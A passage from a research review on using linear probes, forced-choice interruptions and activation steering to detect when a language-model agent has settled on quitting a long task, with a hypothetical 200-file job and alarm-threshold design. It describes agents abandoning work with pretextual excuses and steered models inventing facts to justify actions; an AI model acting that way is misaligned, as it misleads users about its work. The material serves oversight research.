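Two quits and four continued runs make eight pairs. Run A scores higher than all four continued runs. Run C scores higher than D, E and F but lower than B. The probe ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. If we instead call every score above 0.5 a quit, the probe gets A, D, E and F right, for an accuracy of 4/6. Always predicting "continue" also gets 4/6, so accuracy doesn't distinguish the probe's fairly good ranking from no ranking.

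Mehrafarin and Konstas had a similar imbalance, since on average only 17% of the copied activations from one of their models led to a correct answer. They trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, then tested on the natural mixture. Equal numbers stop the probe from favouring the common outcome, but they also make its estimates too high for real use. With a true quit rate of 15%, the correction is

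real odds = probe's odds × (0.15 / 0.85)

A score of 0.85 from the balanced probe then corresponds to a probability of 0.50. The correction doesn't change how the runs are ranked, so AUROC stays the same.

### Checking what the probe has learned

A quick check is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure. The AUROC on held-out tasks should fall to about 0.5, and if it doesn't, there is an error in the procedure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran this check and another that replaced the activations with random noise, and both scores stayed near chance. They also ran the opposite test, adding a feature that encoded the outcome, and the probe reached 1.000. When the real result is weak, this test helps by showing that the probe can find a signal if there is one. But shuffling does not reveal hints of the stop in the text, because it also breaks the link between those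 hints and the labels.

Control tasks test how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that identify parts of speech. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

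| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was not meaningfully better than the linear probe on the real task but could memorise far more, which is a good argument for using a linear probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes the design of the control because random fixed tags may look little like natural language and the best solution is pure memorisation.

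A probe for quitting could score well by detecting how far the run has progressed, because quits may cluster late in a task. Mehrafarin and Konstas had the same problem, because activations from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones. One of their controls shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but removed any other link between activations and labels. For the larger of their two models, the average AUROC was 0.836 with the real labels and 0.552 with the shuffled ones, so position explained little of the result. For the file job, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels among runs that have all just completed file 50.

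The text baseline matters most for testing the claim that activations reveal a decision before the model writes about it. This baseline should receive the whole visible log up to the token where the probe is applied. Kazei compared the refusal probe with four baselines built from features of the question, such as its words and subject. The probe beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 percentage points on one small model and 16.3 on another. On a third, the lead was 2.2 points, which was within the variation between test groups.

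A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) predicts whether an answer will be correct, and its baseline uses only the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token. That baseline reached an AUROC of 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also predicts correctness, but its baselines include a language model fine-tuned to read the same text. That model reached 0.770 and the probe 0.758, a difference well within the margin of error. The two studies used different models and questions, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but a study of quitting would need a stronger baseline like the fine-tuned model.

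A probe that works on unseen coding tasks might still fail on a long translation. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested every probe on each of the other 24 tasks. For the larger model, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types, and probes trained on arithmetic transferred worst. Kazei's probes for correct answers kept about 81% of their advantage over the text baseline on new datasets for one model, but transfer collapsed for two others. If a quitting probe transfers well, it is less likely to depend on the vocabulary or layout of one kind of task, but it could still depend on a signal that many kinds of task share, such as difficulty.

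A probe can pass these checks by detecting information that the model never uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that several models' activations at the end of a line of verse contained information about the upcoming rhyme. They replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions. In the other models they tested, the replacement had almost no effect.

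### Turning scores into an alarm

An alarm threshold that gives few false alarms per check can still give many over a long run. Suppose the probe checks the agent after each of the 200 files, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If these chances were independent, 87% of the runs that finish would trigger at least one. Real errors overlap, so the share would be lower. Ruan and colleagues give the example of two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs, which together pass 98% if they reject the same runs but only 96% if they reject different ones.

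*StopLoss* (2026) solves this for a monitor that predicts failure. It takes the highest checkpoint score from each successful run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these scores exceed it. For quitting, the researcher would do the same with finished runs. With a limit of 4%, the 850 runs that continue would produce 34 false alarms. If the alarm also caught 90 of the 150 quits, 90 of its 124 warnings would be correct.

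Researchers cannot use the same runs to set the threshold and to prove that it works. Ruan and colleagues calculate that to be 95% confident that at least 98% of successful runs pass without a false alarm, a researcher needs 149 fresh successful runs with no false alarms. A monitor that passed only 98% of successful runs would have about a 5% chance of passing all 149, because 0.98^149 is about 0.05. Guaranteeing a 99% pass rate with the same confidence takes 299 runs.

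The remaining measure is lead time, the distance between the first alarm and the first hint in the text. If the alarm sounds after file 52 and the agent first mentions its context after file 60, the lead time is eight files, or roughly 6,400 tokens. An alarm that sounds after the hint has no lead time, since anyone reading the log could have noticed the stop by then. Lowering the threshold lengthens the lead time but adds false alarms, so evaluators need to report lead time and false alarms together. They also need to count the quits that the alarm misses, because a monitor that catches only a few obvious cases could still have a long average lead time.

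Probes for other outcomes give some idea of how early a probe might predict quitting. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), probes predicted the results of a coding agent's future edits better than chance up to 25 steps ahead. In the first round, Ruan and colleagues' probes predicted failure about as well as a simple monitor of the agent's behaviour did two or three rounds later, although such early predictions may mostly reflect how hard the task is.

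A probe with a long lead time may be forecasting the decision to quit rather than detecting it. In the file job, the agent's preference for stopping became permanent at file 57. An alarm after file 52 would forecast a decision the agent had not yet made, as a warning about a difficult file could. An alarm between files 57 and 60 would come after the commitment point and before the explanation, when a probe could detect a decision that the model has made but not yet mentioned.

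## How early is a decision settled, and does steering confirm it?

A linear probe can predict one simple decision, whether a model will call a tool, before the model writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Therefore I am. I Think* with two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each request came with a list of tools, and the model could call one or do something else, such as answer directly or ask for missing details. The requests came from two benchmarks. When2Call tests whether a model can identify when a tool is appropriate, and a set drawn from BFCL mixes requests that a tool can solve with requests that no available tool fits.

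The probe read the activation at the last token before the reasoning began. At layer 20, its AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. AUROC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the late one in over 80% of cases, and the late one almost always matched the model's action. When the two disagreed, the early one was usually wrong.

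But that first activation already reflects the whole prompt. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a reader can predict from the prompt that a sensible model won't call the tool. The main results include no baseline that predicts the choice from the text alone, and the probe compares different requests, not repeated runs of the same one. So the choice was predictable before the reasoning, but the model may not have made it yet.

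### Readable answers that reasoning can still overturn

Answers to yes-or-no questions can be just as readable in advance. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four tasks: judging whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a statement fitted a short logic puzzle. Their probe read the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model began reasoning.

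The researchers also tested how easily the models' answers could be changed. They had GPT-5 make small edits to a model's correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer, then had the model give a final answer based on the edited version. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) | Correct answers overturned by misleading reasoning |
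|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 | 10% to 38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 | 16% to 54% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 | 18% to 40% |

The probe did worst on the logic puzzles, where reasoning helped some models most. This makes sense if those models work out the answer as they write. But the pattern doesn't hold when comparing models on the puzzles alone, since Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and its answers were also the easiest to predict with the probe.

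The anachronism task best shows the difference between a predictable answer and a settled one. The probe could predict the answers almost perfectly, and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 14% of them. But misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the correct answers in every model. Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer forms early but can still change. If quitting works the same way, an agent whose activations predict a stop at file 50 might still finish the job if the next few files convert cleanly.

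How early a probe can predict the answer also depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that relies mostly on recall, the probes could predict the final answer from near the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance throughout, so the researchers used a probe that combines activations from all the reasoning so far. A quitting probe that reads only one token might also fail.

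Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with another language model that read the reasoning and reported whether it had reached an answer. The probes did far better on the easy questions, but the other model was a weak text baseline because its instructions discouraged it from working out the answer itself. A model could guess the answers to many easy questions from the questions alone.

In a few runs of one small experiment, the model recommended the opposite of the answer read from its activations just beforehand. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but 194 of 210 runs recommended walking. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to read which option the model was leaning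 towards just before its recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" for five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving and for 10 of the 16 that went on to recommend walking. It answered "walk" for only 17% of activations from unrelated prompts, so this was not its default answer. But six runs are very few, and the oracle was unreliable. Even when given activations from the recommendation itself, it identified "walk" in only 11 of 16 runs.

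### Finding the commitment point

To find when a model commits to a decision, a researcher interrupts the run at successive tokens. Each time, they force a choice by appending a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and compare the probabilities the model gives to the options.

It is not enough to let the model carry on from each interruption. If the model always picks its most likely next token, restarting it from any point reproduces the text it has already written. Every restart then ends in the same answer, so the model would seem to have committed at the very first token. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* proves this and avoids the problem by using the probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, it computes

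δ_t = log P(yes | text up to t) − log P(no | text up to t)

P(yes) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of ways to write "yes", and P(no) does the same for "no". If these totals are 0.08 and 0.01, δ is log 8, or about 2.1, and "yes" has 89% of the probability shared between the two answers. The commitment point and the lead are then

t_commit = the first t before the answer appears at which |δ_t| ≥ 2 and from which the preferred answer is always the final one

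lead = t_answer − t_commit

Suppose the model writes "yes" at token 60, and δ is 2.4, −0.6, 1.1, 2.6 and 3.0 at tokens 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The commitment point is token 40, and the lead is 20 tokens. Token 10 doesn't count because the preference later reversed, and token 30 doesn't count because the margin was too small.

The paper applied this to Qwen3-4B-Instruct as it filled in a five-line template, for instance to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. On average, the model settled on its verdict 17 to 31 tokens before writing it, in responses where the verdict came after 37 to 54 tokens. In eight runs, the model settled on a wrong answer before writing it, so δ tracks what the model will write rather than what is true.

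These leads are less impressive than they look, because the visible text can reveal the answer before the model states it. In the even-or-odd version, the template makes the model write the total, then "even" or "odd", and then the verdict, so a reader would know the verdict once the total appeared. A study of quitting would have to measure the lead over both the final answer and the first text that reveals it.

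Three other studies interrupted runs in a similar way but used different rules for when a choice counts as settled: *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026), and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026).

| Study | Decision | When it counts as settled | When this happened |
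|---|---|---|---|
| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | An agent's next move in a maze | The preferred move never changes again | Median of 49% through the reasoning |
| Scalena and colleagues | The answer to a maths, logic or science problem | Confidence makes its largest jump | On average 13–23% through for Gemma 4 and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b |
| Dalton | The answer to an addition problem | The answer is correct at every later check | By halfway in at most 18.8% of runs |

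Of these studies, the agent study examines the decision most like quitting, because its model, gpt-oss-20b, chooses an action. The model received a text map with a key, a locked door and a goal, reasoned about it, and moved one cell. For each of 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points, typically 20 tokens apart, and compared the probabilities of the four moves.

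The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Only 37.0% of decisions settled before the model first mentioned any move as an option in its reasoning. But in the 753 decisions where the model stated a clear conclusion in its reasoning, the preference had almost always settled before that conclusion, by a median of 523 tokens.

The previous section recommended training a quitting probe only on activations from before the first hint of quitting. If quitting follows the same pattern as these moves, most runs will contain no settled decision that early, so the probe can only forecast one. High confidence does not guarantee that a decision is settled, since even when the model gave a move more than 90% probability, its preference later switched at least once in 8.9% of cases.

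Scalena and colleagues describe a much more abrupt process. They forced an answer after each sentence of reasoning and found that one sentence often took the model from no clear answer to its final one. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The maze study found gradual settling in the same model, so the difference must come from the tasks or the methods. Selection probably contributes to it. Scalena and colleagues left out runs where the model was already correct without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so every remaining run had to contain a large rise.

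They also argue that the text after the jump has little to no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed numbers before it. When they changed half of the numbers after the jump, however, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs, so later text could still change many of these answers.

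Dalton makes the most direct case that being able to read a model's answer early does not mean the model has committed to it. In a test, two versions of Olmo-3-7B got 98% or 99% of two- and four-digit sums right with no reasoning. When they reasoned, the answer was hard to obtain for most of the process. Accuracy fell to between 17% and 22% when Dalton interrupted the reasoning two-thirds of the way through and demanded an answer. With the complete reasoning, it rose to between 89% and 96%.

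Interrupting a model can create some of the instability that the interruption is supposed to measure. A model stopped in the middle of a column of digits may give a partial result, even if the full answer is still recoverable from its activations. Dalton's rule is also unusually strict, since a run that ends in a wrong answer never counts as settled. Dalton recommends checking an early probe reading against the probabilities the model gives to its answers, whether the preference lasts, and the effect of interventions.

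### What steering adds

Neither a probe nor a forced choice shows what the decision depends on, so Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the tool-calling decision. As is standard, their steering direction was the difference between mean activations, in this case from runs with and without a tool call. For each model and benchmark, they steered 100 held-out cases towards a call and another 100 away from one.

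| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed at low, middle and high dose | Calls induced at low, middle and high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, although the lowest high-dose figure here is 11%. In seven of the eight series, a larger dose flipped more choices, as we would expect if the direction affects the decision. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped no choices. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, although they tested only one control direction.

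These flips do not show that the choice was settled before the reasoning. The direction came from activations before the reasoning, but the researchers added it throughout the prompt and the model's output. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned than when it answered directly. On When2Call, the strongest steering induced calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without, possibly because reasoning gives the steering more tokens to act on.

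Steering also seems to have changed mainly the decisions that were close. On When2Call, the cases in which Qwen3-4B switched to a tool call had averaged 420 tokens of reasoning without steering, compared with 158 for those that did not switch. The cases that switched had longer unsteered reasoning in all eight comparisons, though in one the difference was tiny.

### Damage, mixed concepts and missing effects

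A large enough push in any direction can damage a model, and a damaged model also changes its answers. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a model reduced to guessing would change about half of them. Cox and colleagues controlled for this with random directions r that were the same size as their probe direction w but unrelated to it:

r·w = 0 and ‖r‖ = ‖w‖

When steering was strong, the random directions often flipped close to 50% of answers. The probe direction flipped more in every combination of model and task, which is evidence that it carries something relevant to the answer. The gap was widest in the larger models because the random directions affected them less. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the probe direction was tested only on questions the model had answered correctly, while the random directions were tested on a sample of all questions.

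The researchers also tracked how often they could no longer extract an answer from the output. This happened more often as the steering got stronger, and it ended most of their tests early. Dropping these outputs and reporting only the flip rate would hide much of the damage.

Even a direction that passes these checks may not represent the decision. Cox and colleagues identified the words that each of their directions most promotes. For anachronisms, several models' directions promoted "impossible", and for social acceptability some promoted "inappropriate" or "unacceptable". These directions seem to represent the judgement behind an answer rather than the answer. The tool-calling direction could similarly represent the judgement that one of the tools fits the request. A direction for quitting could reflect a mix of difficulty, length and errors instead of the decision to quit.

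In several other experiments, steering had little or no effect even though the information was readable:

| Model and decision | What the activations revealed | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, anachronisms (Cox and colleagues) | The answer before reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 | Negligible compared with random directions |
| gpt-oss-20b, next move in a maze (*The belief-action gap in language model agents*) | How decided the model was | Intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction of equal size |
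| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, yes-or-no verdict (*When Does a Language Model Commit?*) | The value of δ | Average shift of 0.115 in δ, against an average margin of 2.58, and no changed verdicts |
| Olmo-3-7B, carrying a digit in addition (Dalton) | Whether a digit had to be carried | No better than random directions of equal size |

In the maze, changing the text worked far better than changing the activations. The researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning, asserting that its second choice was correct. This always changed the model's preference when it had assigned less than 70% probability to the move it eventually made. When that probability was at least 95%, the added sentence still changed the preference in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence did so in only 9.6%. The written reasoning affected the decision, so the failed steering doesn't mean the decision was already fixed.

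A failed steering test is informative only if the method can work at all. Han and colleagues checked this by steering at the point where the model writes its answer, where pushing it towards another answer should have been most effective. Steering there changed none of 400 answers, so they treated their steering results as uninterpretable.

The researchers then tried a stronger intervention on puzzles with several named candidates. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its activation with one from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without intervention. An intervention can therefore control the model's next words without changing its decision. In a quitting study, making the model write "I'll stop here" would not prove that the researcher had found what makes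 it stop.

In one of this experiment's two controls, random noise of equal size had almost no effect. In the other, replacing the activation with a real one from a random position in the same run stopped the model from naming the original candidate in nearly half of cases. Random noise can therefore be too weak a control, so a study should also include real activations from irrelevant moments.

### What models write after steering

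Steering often made the reasoning longer. When Esakkiraja and colleagues suppressed tool calls in GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, the average reasoning length rose from 623 to 1,262 tokens in cases where the model changed its decision. Reasoning also grew in some groups of cases where the model kept its original choice, such as from 208 to 477 tokens when they suppressed calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In three of the eight such groups, it stayed about the same or became slightly shorter.

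When steering changed the model's choice, the new reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering towards a tool call, its reasoning included the same mismatch but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

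Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals and sorted the changes into six categories. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which Qwen3-4B switched to a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered response invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged a problem and dismissed it with a weak argument. These figures probably overstate how freely the model makes up excuses. In many of these cases, no tool fitted the request or a necessary detail was missing, so a model steered into a call had to invent something.

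Suppressing a call is more like quitting, because the model reasons its way out of an action it could have taken. The judges saw less invention and more hesitation here. They agreed on 27 such flips for Qwen3-4B on When2Call and attributed 18 to repeated hedging and re-evaluation. In one case, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the available tool could search by city. The steered model questioned whether it also needed the state, wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, and told the user that the request was incomplete. An agent that gave this kind of reason for quitting would sound careful, but the researchers know that their steering caused it.

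Cox and colleagues sorted the reasoning by whether its claims were true and whether its conclusion followed from them. Sometimes the model produced a false claim that supported the steered answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and sometimes it stated the facts correctly but drew the opposite conclusion. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

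The paper emphasises these two patterns, but incoherent reasoning was more common than either. Of the 200 classified responses that the researchers rechecked, 47 had originally been labelled as having false claims and a valid conclusion, 40 as having true claims and an invalid conclusion, and 108 as having both faults. Many of the flips therefore came with general damage to the reasoning.

The contradictory conclusions could mean that the model's answer bypasses its written reasoning. They could also mean that the steering pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no", because the researchers kept steering while it wrote its final answer. The researchers suggest switching the steering off just before the answer to tell these explanations apart.

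### A design for continue-or-quit decisions

No published study appears to have run these tests on quitting. What follows is a proposed design, and all of its numbers are invented.

The researcher would start with tasks that the model sometimes quits and sometimes finishes, such as the 200-file conversion. They would then measure q, the share of continuations from a given point that end in a quit, which the labelling method of Kortukov and colleagues would also give. This is better than measuring the probability that the agent stops right now, which can hardly reveal a decision settled long before the quit. If the agent had at least an even chance of stopping after each of files 57, 58 and 59, it would get past all three at most one time in eight.

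The researcher saves the run after every tenth file, samples 30 continuations from each point, and then checks every file near where q changes. The commitment point is the first checkpoint from which q stays at or above 0.9 until the agent stops. With only 30 continuations, the estimate of q has a standard error of about 0.05 when the true value is 0.9, so points near the threshold would need more continuations. The researcher should not ask the agent whether it wants to stop, because the question offers it a chance to stop and the test would then measure bailing instead.

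Suppose q is 0.2 after file 40, 0.5 after file 50 and at least 0.9 from file 55 onward, and the agent first mentions its context after file 60. The agent would then have committed to stopping five files before it stated a reason. If it had mentioned its context after file 52 instead, the mention would have come before the commitment. Applying a text baseline at the same checkpoints would show whether errors or other visible events had already made the stop predictable by file 55.

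For steering, the researcher would compute a direction from runs of the same task at the same file, before any hint. They would add it only while the agent converts files 45 to 47 and then switch it off. The push could then affect the ending only through what the agent computed or wrote in that window, and could not directly favour the words of a closing message. Several comparisons would run alongside it:

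| Comparison | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Many random directions of equal size | Whether any push of that size makes the agent stop |
| A direction from an unrelated choice, and real activations from irrelevant moments | Whether realistic but irrelevant changes do the same |
| A direction that makes the model write less | Whether the effect is only a preference for short output |
| The same push after the commitment point | Whether the decision is harder to change once settled |
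| The same push at the start of a closing message | Whether the method can change the agent's behaviour at all |

Damage is a bigger problem here than on a yes-or-no question, because a confused agent is likely to stop. If steering raised the quit rate from 15% to 60%, and random directions raised it to 40%, more than half of the increase could be due to damage. With 100 runs in each group, the remaining 20-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 34 points. Checking the converted files would also help, since a rise in errors would be another sign of damage.

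Subtracting the direction in runs that are likely to end in a quit would be a more convincing test. If the agent then converted all 200 files correctly, and subtracting random directions did not have this effect, damage would be a poor explanation, because a damaged agent rarely does more correct work.

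## Does the model track how much it has left to write?

The activations of several small language models contain a rough estimate of how much text is still to come. No published study appears to have tested whether this estimate drops before a model quits. A drop would be relevant to the common excuses that the answer is too long or that the context is nearly full.

Just after the agent with 200 files converts file 60, how much more it will write depends on whether it is about to quit, but the amount of work left and the room left in its context do not.

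| Quantity after file 60 | Agent that will finish | Agent about to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Text it will still write | 112,000 tokens | About 100 tokens |
| Text the remaining work would take | 112,000 tokens | 112,000 tokens |
| Room left in the context | 152,000 tokens | 152,000 tokens |

An agent that plans to stop early will write less than the remaining work requires. It might do so because it wrongly estimates that the work will not fit in its remaining budget. So an estimate of length, an estimate of the remaining budget and a plan to stop early are separate things, and the best evidence so far concerns only the estimate of length.

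### Predicting the end of a response

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens remaining in a response:

r_t = T − t

Here t is the current token and T is the total length, including the marker that ends the response. The researchers cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and left out those that reached this limit, because their T is unknown.

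The researchers compared two probes. One predicted T from the activation at the last token of the prompt, then subtracted one for each token written. The other made a new prediction from the activations at every token, so its estimate could also rise. If the second probe is more accurate, the activations must gain information about length while the model writes. The baseline prediction was always the dataset median.

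The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on five natural-language datasets and two artificial ones, in which the model counted up or down. The table shows some of the average errors for Llama, in tokens.

| Dataset | Median guess | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
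| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Long reasoning (OpenThoughts) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |

When the researchers scored the first probe on total length alone, its error on natural-language data was 57% to 88% of the baseline's, depending on the model and dataset. The second probe beat the median guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in five. On the long reasoning problems, which are probably the closest to an agent's work, it did worse than the countdown for two of the three models.

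### What limits the prediction

The prompt's text also contains much of the information about length. For Llama on GSM8K, the median guess missed the total length by 58.7 tokens and the prompt probe missed it by 42.3. A simple predictor that used only the question's length and vocabulary missed by 50.5, achieving half of the probe's improvement over the median guess. A stronger text baseline might have recovered more.

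Chance sets another limit. When the researchers generated ten responses to each GSM8K question, each response differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. No probe that reads only the prompt can predict this variation. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, measured it more thoroughly by having Qwen3-32B answer 300 prompts 200 times each. The lengths for one prompt roughly followed a normal distribution, whose standard deviation σ grew with the mean length μ:

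σ ≈ 0.149μ + 27

lowest possible average error = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

For responses that average 900 tokens, σ is about 160 and the lowest possible error is about 130 tokens. Shi and colleagues tried several kinds of predictor, and all had errors close to this limit.

A within-task comparison of quitting has to use activations from later in the run. The activation at the end of the prompt is the same in every run of a task, so it cannot show which of ten runs will quit.

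The probes also transferred unevenly between datasets. Those that Merzouk and colleagues trained on natural-language data beat the median guess on another dataset in 29 of 44 tests, but those trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28. Transfer could fail even between natural-language datasets. A Llama probe trained on long reasoning had an error of 107.9 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 70.2 for the median guess. A length probe trained on maths answers may therefore be of little use on a coding agent.

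### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they are about to reconsider something. Merzouk and colleagues found 55 uses of the word in 1,287 responses by Qwen3-4B to GSM8K questions. The predicted remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average at these points, whereas it fell by 0.7 at comparable points elsewhere.

The model might have found a mistake and raised its estimate of the work left, or the probe might have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever "Wait" appears. The probe could have learned this because "Wait" usually comes before a lot more text. It reads the activation after the model has processed the word, and its input includes the token's starting vector. The comparison points were at other words, so they do not rule out this second explanation.

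The paper's illustrated example doesn't settle the matter. The prediction jumped from 71 to 277 at "Wait", when 802 tokens remained. It had already risen from 7 to 71 over the previous two tokens, but the second was a paragraph break after the answer, which itself suggests that more text will follow. A better test would check whether the size of the jump predicts how much the model writes after different uses of "Wait".

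### Making a response longer or shorter

Merzouk and colleagues also steered Llama on 1,319 GSM8K questions. They added the probe's direction at one layer throughout each response. A positive α was intended to lengthen the response. The table shows the average length in tokens.

| Layer | α = −8 | α = −4 | No steering | α = +4 | α = +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 |
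| 16 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

At layer 24, response length increased steadily with α, and the text stayed fairly close to what the model would normally write. The effects were much less consistent at the other layers. An α of +4 shortened responses at layer 8, but at layer 16 it made 67% of responses reach the 1,024-token limit.

The researchers chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing the results. They did not try random directions or check whether the steered answers were correct. As they acknowledge, the experiment shows that the direction can change length, but not that the model normally uses it to decide when to stop. To show that it does, they would need to remove or replace the natural signal during ordinary writing. The main models were small, and the "Wait" and steering results each come from one model on one dataset.

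Studies of reasoning models have found similar effects. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the length of a model's reasoning from its activations before the reasoning began, with correlations above 0.8. They also shortened the reasoning by steering the activations, which made the end-of-reasoning token more likely. But their steering direction was the difference between activations on hard and easy maths questions, so it mixes length with difficulty.

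*Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) instead predicted what fraction of its reasoning a model had completed. If a model is 60% of the way through after 300 tokens, it has 200 left. Steering the model towards a later stage shortened its reasoning. On one seating puzzle, the model had not reached an answer after 2,048 tokens without steering, but with steering it gave the correct answer after 806. For the file job, the predicted fraction should be about 0.3 after file 60 if the agent is going to finish, and close to 1 if it is about to quit.

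Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* that activations just before the final answer differ clearly from those between earlier steps. Steering towards these end-of-reasoning activations also shortened the reasoning. In all of these experiments, the model was ending a response or its reasoning, not abandoning a larger task.

### Room left and unfinished runs

Estimating how much room is left requires the size of the context window and the amount already used. *LARFT* (2026) separates the length a model is going to write from the length it has already written. The planned length became readable from activations at around layer 10, while the length so far was readable from layer 2. But the model may not be able to report the length so far accurately, even when it is readable from activations.

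In *Context Language Models* (2026), researchers asked three models to estimate the number of tokens in prompts of different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 was the most accurate. Including a token count in the prompt improved the estimates, especially when the count appeared close to the question. A model that underestimates how much context it has used would overestimate how much is left, which should make it less likely to stop for lack of space.

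*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents how much more budget they would need to finish a task. The study first recorded complete runs, then replayed each one up to successive points and asked the same model to estimate a range or state that finishing was impossible. Every combination of the five models and four kinds of task produced more underestimates than overestimates. The models that raised concerns about length in the Hanoi experiment made the opposite error when counting tokens. Underestimating the remaining work should lead an agent to run out of budget, not to quit early, so misjudged length cannot be a general explanation for quitting. It could still explain quitting in runs where a model overestimates.

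Neither of these studies looked for an estimate of the remaining budget in the activations. Merzouk and colleagues could not test whether a model's activations predict that a response will exceed its limit, because they excluded the responses that did. This removed 31% to 37.5% of Llama's responses on OpenThoughts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) keeps such runs, marks them as unfinished and records how far each one got. A study of quitting could do the same and record quitting as a separate outcome.

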